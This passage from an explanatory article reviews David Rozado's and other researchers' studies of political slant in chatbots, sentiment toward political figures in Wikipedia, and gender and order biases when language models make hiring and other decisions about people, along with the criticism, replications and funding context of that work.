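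In the other group, the evidence itself had a political setting. The models assessed research designs, news articles, economic trends and the behaviour of protesters, while the team varied the source, the groups involved or which side the result favoured. Here the left-leaning asymmetry was larger, and more capable models did no better. Rozado concluded that leading models are learning to ignore a person's politics when they are irrelevant, but remain sensitive to political framing.

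The experiments with political evidence are harder to interpret. If earlier research strongly supports a policy, a careful reader has some reason to be more sceptical of a new study that finds the opposite than of one that agrees, even if both have the same design. A model could therefore treat two mirrored studies differently without being unfair. That explanation doesn't apply to the proofs, because the author's politics has no bearing on whether a proof is valid. Rozado gave no effect sizes in the update, so it is unclear how much either asymmetry would matter in practice.

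The team tried instructing the models to take a centrist position, reason rigorously or ignore irrelevant political cues. They also tried having the models spend more effort on reasoning. Each remedy reduced the asymmetry, but none removed it.

The next step is to give people some of the same tasks, once an ethics board has approved the study. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the models are more or less consistent than the people who might otherwise make the judgements. The team submitted the results to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as "Beyond Viewpoint Affinity". By late November 2026, no published version or news of acceptance had appeared.

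Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, found a related effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that leading models mark down an argument when it doesn't fit the expected politics of its supposed source. They might mark down a conservative's case for a carbon tax, for example, or a socialist's case for lower taxes. Because this bias can penalise either side, a test that reports only an average left–right difference could miss it.

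### Findings by other researchers

Other researchers have found a left-leaning slant in chatbots, though its size varies greatly with the method. A group from Dartmouth and Stanford showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to judge the answers. The respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Asking a model to be more neutral reduced the perceived slant. Using human judges avoids relying on a biased AI judge, but it measures how an answer looks to readers, not whether it is accurate.

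The Washington Post later put the group's questions to six models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), limiting each answer to 30 words. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave both sides. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones.

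The word limit drew the same kind of criticism as forced choices had. Anthropic told the Post that the test did not reflect normal use and that its model Claude usually has more room for context. OpenAI could not replicate the results. One critic replicated them and then removed the word limit, and GPT-5.5's share of purely left-leaning answers fell from 80% to 62%. When the critic removed all of the Post's instructions on length and style, the share fell to 34%.

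The choice of questions matters too. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and a model that argues only against conquest isn't necessarily left-wing. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises a similar objection, that some positions counted as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. But when the critic reran the test without fringe questions and also counted answers that covered both sides but preferred one, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned at least slightly left.

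OpenAI had published a much more favourable assessment of its own models in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies. That percentage covers all replies, most of which are presumably not about politics, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

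The change of government in Washington seems to have had little effect on chatbots' politics. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings think tank gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the new government.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, looked for subtler differences. They asked models to argue for and against 50 pairs of political counterparts, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. An AI judge then scored the responses for sentiment consistency, which is high when the tone and framing match within a pair, and helpfulness consistency, which is high when the model answers fully. The team used both scores because a model can appear balanced by hedging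 on everything.

Four models appear in both this study and the Post's test:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33% | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 41% | 73% |

Gemini looks far more balanced than GPT-5.5 in the Post's test, but the two are nearly equal on tone and framing. A model can mention both sides and still treat them differently. Older versions of Gemini came last in Rozado's 2025 ranking, so rankings may change with the method or the model version. The paired topics involve different people, such as Obama and Reagan, who may deserve different treatment. Rozado's proofs and CVs avoid this problem.

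Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be more consistent. They used about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward was an answer's balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score, so an empty answer received no reward however neutral it was. Sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and helpfulness consistency from 52% to 95%, higher than in any leading model they tested.

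Training may therefore achieve more than the prompts in Rozado's experiments, although the two teams used different tests. Its results depend on what the trainers count as balanced. Phan and colleagues used the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer, both written by an AI model, and acknowledged that lopsided samples would produce a lopsided result.

### Whether aligned models must lean left

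Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that alignment, the effort to make models helpful, harmless and honest, inevitably makes them lean left. He doesn't consider this a fault. To make a model harmless, developers train it to avoid hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, aims Hagendorff associates with the left, but not to honour authority, loyalty or tradition. An honest model's answers have to fit the evidence, which he says people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He also cites research in which training models to be more truthful made them lean further left. In his view, researchers such as Rozado who present the slant as a danger are in effect arguing against alignment.

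Part of this argument fits Rozado and Tetlock's framework, in which a preference that comes from following the evidence isn't bias. But honesty can't explain why a model would rate the same proof differently when only the author's politics change. Honesty also can't determine whether the electoral college should be abolished, a question on which GPT-5.5 took the left-leaning side in the Post's test.

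The claim that the slant is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the Qwen experiment, in which the model became both more balanced and more helpful. Hagendorff considers neutrality neither achievable nor desirable, so he could reply that such balance gives harmful views too much weight. That would be a reason not to train models this way, but it wouldn't show that the slant is inevitable.

Hagendorff also cites Rozado's 2024 study to support his claim that the slant appears to enter after a model's first training. Rozado had called that evidence inconclusive, and his 2025 report found a mild left-leaning slant in base models too.

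## The Manhattan Institute, Substack, X and funders

Rozado publishes in academic journals, in his own newsletter and through think tanks. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has published four of his reports: a brief on ChatGPT (March 2023), a study of Wikipedia (June 2024), a ranking of chatbots on four measures (January 2025) and a study of how models choose between people (January 2026).

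The institute presents Rozado as an outside researcher. Its press release for the latest study, *New Report* (2026), identified him as "David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand". The release for the 2025 ranking, *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025), called him a researcher. In *Now We've Got Proof that Wikipedia is Biased*, The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, described him as a senior fellow of the institute, but the institute doesn't use that title in its own reports and releases about him. It is unclear whether the institute commissioned or paid for any of the four.

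### Sentiment in Wikipedia articles

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), Rozado measured how positively English Wikipedia articles describe people and organisations on the left and the right. He compiled 1,628 terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists, news outlets and think tanks. He relied mainly on existing lists, such as Wikipedia's list of members of Congress, to avoid hand-picking the terms.

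He then searched an October 2022 copy of Wikipedia for paragraphs that mentioned these names. GPT-3.5 labelled up to about 200 mentions of each name as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and he averaged the labels. For example, the published data include seven passages about the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. The model labelled four positive, two neutral and one negative, for an average of (4 − 1) / 7 = 0.43.

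Right-leaning names had lower average sentiment scores than left-leaning ones among US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news outlets, and among Western prime ministers. Passages about right-leaning figures more often conveyed anger and disgust, while passages about left-leaning figures more often conveyed joy. Rozado called the overall tendency mild to moderate. He found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

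He also looked for the same pattern in AI systems. He trained word embeddings on Wikipedia, measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words, and repeated the measurement with embeddings from OpenAI. The two sets of results were mildly to moderately correlated. Rozado thought the most likely explanation was that Wikipedia had influenced the models, since OpenAI had used it to train earlier ones.

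Rozado acknowledged that something else could have shaped both Wikipedia and the OpenAI embeddings. News coverage is an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors cite it and AI companies train on it. The embeddings also came from a model OpenAI offers separately from ChatGPT, so the correlation doesn't show that Wikipedia changed ChatGPT's answers. Rozado was more cautious in City Journal, the institute's magazine, calling the evidence preliminary and the similarity slight.

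The most detailed reply from Wikipedia's side was Tilman Bayer's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* (2024), published in The Signpost, a newspaper written by the site's volunteers. Bayer praised Rozado for publishing the data but noted that he had not compared the model's labels with human ones, though he had done so in his study of headlines. Rozado had tried the method on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", and the averages came out as expected. That is a weak test of whether the method can measure much smaller differences, such as those between two groups of senators. Labelling is harder in cases like that of the Yankee Institute, which the model labelled negative although the passage only reports that a union had clashed with it.

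Bayer also objected that eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, while Wikipedia's editors come from around the world. Left–right comparisons across countries are hard to interpret. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison one of the most positive, although both led Australia's centre-right Liberal Party.

Bayer's most important objection concerned the standard of neutrality. Rozado expected an unbiased encyclopedia to treat both sides with equal sentiment on average. Wikipedia instead asks editors to represent the views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. If those sources criticise one party's politicians more, an editor who follows this policy will produce articles with unequal sentiment. Bayer compared this with Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. The list is 97% male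 because of an imbalance in mathematics, not because of the editors.

The study is therefore better evidence of a difference in tone than of bias among editors. Comparing articles with the sources they cite could help separate the two, but it wouldn't show whether editors choose their sources fairly, and many conservatives dispute that they do. The study also covers only a single date. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* describes earlier research by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who found that articles on US politics were becoming more neutral on average as Wikipedia grew.

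Press coverage was often less careful than the study. Rozado had written of "suggestive evidence" and wanted Wikipedia to give its editors better tools for spotting bias, but The American Spectator claimed proof in its headline. Coverage also distorted criticism of the study. The Telegraph and GB News cited Bayer as a critic who accused the report itself of bias. Bayer commented under Bri and Smallbones's *Like the BBC, often useful but not impartial* (2024), a Signpost article about the coverage, that this was not quite what he had said.

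In December 2024 Rozado posted a count of mentions of political extremism in Wikipedia, which found about three times as many mentions of the far right as of the far left. He asked whether editors' choices or wider historical developments explained the disparity. AllSides now lists the count among seven studies that it says show left-wing bias at Wikipedia.

### The newsletter and the hiring study

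Rozado posted those figures in his Substack newsletter, Rozado's Visual Analytics. Its archive shows 12 posts between February 2024 and May 2025. Some are quick tests of new models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Others summarise a think-tank report on the day it comes out, or give an early version of a paper. He posted his comparison of 24 models in February 2024, and PLOS ONE published it that July. He also shares charts and links to his work on X, as @DavidRozado.

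Rozado first published his study of hiring in a post, *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, on 19 May 2025. He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. He covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. AI models had written all the CVs and job descriptions.

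The model compared each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that ignored the names would choose the same CV both times, whether for its content or because it came first, and so pick the woman once and the man once. An overall preference for one sex must therefore come from the names.

The models chose the woman in 56.9% of decisions. If *a* is the share of pairs in which the woman won both times, and *b* the share in which the man did, then:

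share of women chosen = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

A result of 56.9% means that the share of pairs in which the woman won with either CV was 13.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. All 22 models favoured women.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models picked the first candidate in 63.5% of decisions, which is about twice as far from an even split as their preference for women. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second. Rozado took this as a sign that the models' well-written justifications did not reflect principled reasoning.

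When he replaced the names with neutral labels and gave each label to men and women equally often, the preference for women disappeared. It also nearly disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, with women averaging 8.65 and men 8.61. The bias showed up mainly when a model had to choose between two similar candidates. It might matter less when one candidate is clearly better, although employers often make their final choice between similar people.

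PeerJ Computer Science, a peer-reviewed journal, published the study in 2026 as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, with the same main figures. Rozado also reported there that models chose women more often for professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). He described most of his effects as very small to moderate, but noted that small biases can add up over many applicants.

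Other researchers have confirmed parts of this. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found that GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of paired comparisons. Order had a far larger effect, with the model choosing the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman.

The preference for women is less general than Rozado's results suggest. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job adverts to ask several mid-sized open models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Like Rozado, they found women did better in occupations where women are common. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews such conflicting results, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered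 language in the adverts.

### Decisions about promotions, loans and layoffs

The Manhattan Institute's January 2026 report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), builds on the hiring study. It opens with a recent résumé experiment whose results match those of Rozado's post, then applies the same swapping method to 24 kinds of decision. Being chosen benefits the person in 12 of them, such as promotions, mortgages and organ transplants, and harms the person in the other 12, such as layoffs, evictions and deportations.

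For each kind of decision, AI models wrote 50 documents, such as application letters or medical reports. Rozado put a name and a stated gender at the top of each and asked 20 models to choose between two people. He then swapped the names and genders and asked again, for about 24,000 decisions in each half of the experiment.

| Experiment | Who the models chose more often | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
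| Hiring, names only | Women | 56.9% |
| Hiring, names and stated gender | Women | 58.9% |
| Hiring, order of candidates | First candidate | 63.5% |
| Favourable decisions, names and stated gender | Women | 56.4% |
| Favourable decisions, names only | Women | 54.1% |
| Favourable decisions, order of candidates | First candidate | 57.2% |
| Unfavourable decisions, names and stated gender | Men | 51.3% |

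Women had a statistically significant advantage in 10 of the 12 favourable decisions, all except the two medical ones (organ transplants and emergency treatment). In the unfavourable decisions the models treated men and women almost equally, except that they more often blamed the man for a couple's conflict.

This contrast makes a simple explanation unlikely. Models that just tended to pick women's names would also have laid off and evicted more women, while models that favoured women in general would have chosen noticeably more men for these outcomes. Both tendencies could exist and cancel out, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

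Rozado ran a parallel experiment with Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Most models showed no significant difference. When he pooled all the favourable decisions, the models chose white candidates slightly less often, but the association was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). The association disappeared when he removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names. He found no significant differences in the unfavourable decisions.

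He recommended that organisations hide names and other signs of gender or ethnicity from the model where possible. He also advised them to ask the model for each decision several times with the candidates in random order, average the results, and keep checking outcomes by group. He cautioned that real applications may contain cues that the AI-written documents lacked.

### A European report, grants and honorary posts

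Rozado has also published with a British think tank, the Centre for Policy Studies, which released *The Politics of AI* (2024) on 28 October 2024. *How does your AI assistant vote?* (Silvera, 2024) describes the think tank as right-leaning. Rozado asked 24 models about policy in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and 23 gave left-leaning answers in almost every category. The exception was a model its developer had designed to be right of centre. On housing, for example, the models stressed rent controls and rarely mentioned building more homes.

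In a newsletter post the same day, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado wrote that earlier research had concentrated on American issues and often relied on forced-choice questions. In his analysis, a GPT model judged the answers, with the same risk of bias as in his 2025 ranking. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), Federico Ricciuti instead asked models to take a position in virtual elections. He also found a left-leaning slant, but it varied by country.

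Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* lists a $50,000 grant for Rozado's work with Philip Tetlock on truth-seeking and bias. The blog's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications that year. In May 2025 the Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, launched a $1 million programme for AI projects that promote truth-seeking. Rozado's student Jared Amende won one of its first grants, with Rozado as collaborator, for a project on measuring and adjusting models' answers to political orientation tests. According to Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, the grants ranged from $1,000 to $10,000 and winners had 90 days to build a prototype.

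The University of Buckingham in England lists Rozado as an honorary research fellow in economics and international studies but gives no start date. In August 2024, RealClearWire's *Every Leading Large Language Model Leans Left Politically* also linked him to Heterodox Academy, an American group that promotes a wider range of viewpoints at universities.

Rozado presented his three political models at a Hoover Institution conference on 21 March 2025. Several participants preferred a market of models with different politics to a government rule on neutrality. Companies could publish each model's measured slant, and users could choose. Rozado had argued for customisable AI systems in his newsletter a year earlier.

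### Whether the publisher's politics matter

Much of this support comes from conservative, free-market or free-speech organisations. Bayer noted that the Manhattan Institute had published, and possibly commissioned, the Wikipedia study, and that it presumably found the results "not too objectionable". The concern is reasonable even if every number is correct, because a conservative think tank has more reason to publish a study that finds left-wing bias than one that finds none, and readers see only the published studies.

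Politics can also affect how a publisher presents a result. The Manhattan Institute used the Trump administration's announcement of a $500 billion investment in AI to promote the 2025 ranking. In its more restrained release for the 2026 report, the institute called the effects "measurable, albeit modest".

Rozado's reports include results that don't suit a conservative argument, such as the equal treatment of British politicians in Wikipedia and the near-equal treatment of men and women in layoffs. Several of his findings have passed peer review. His 15 tests of ChatGPT appeared in Social Sciences, his comparison of 24 models in PLOS ONE, and the hiring study in PeerJ Computer Science. Think tanks published the Wikipedia study, the 2025 ranking, the European analysis and the 2026 report without a journal's review.

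Independent replication is a better guide to the reliability of Rozado's findings than the publisher's name. Researchers with no link to the Manhattan Institute have also found that chatbots give left-leaning answers and, in paired comparisons, prefer female job candidates. The Wikipedia study has less support because its conclusion depends on unchecked labels and a disputed standard of neutrality.

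Others can test part of that, because Rozado published the Wikipedia paragraphs with the model's labels. They could relabel a sample by hand and see whether the difference remains. He also released the CVs, job descriptions and prompts from the hiring study, and every model decision from the 2026 report. Companies change and withdraw their models, so researchers may not be able to repeat the experiments exactly, but they can still check his calculations against the models' original answers.
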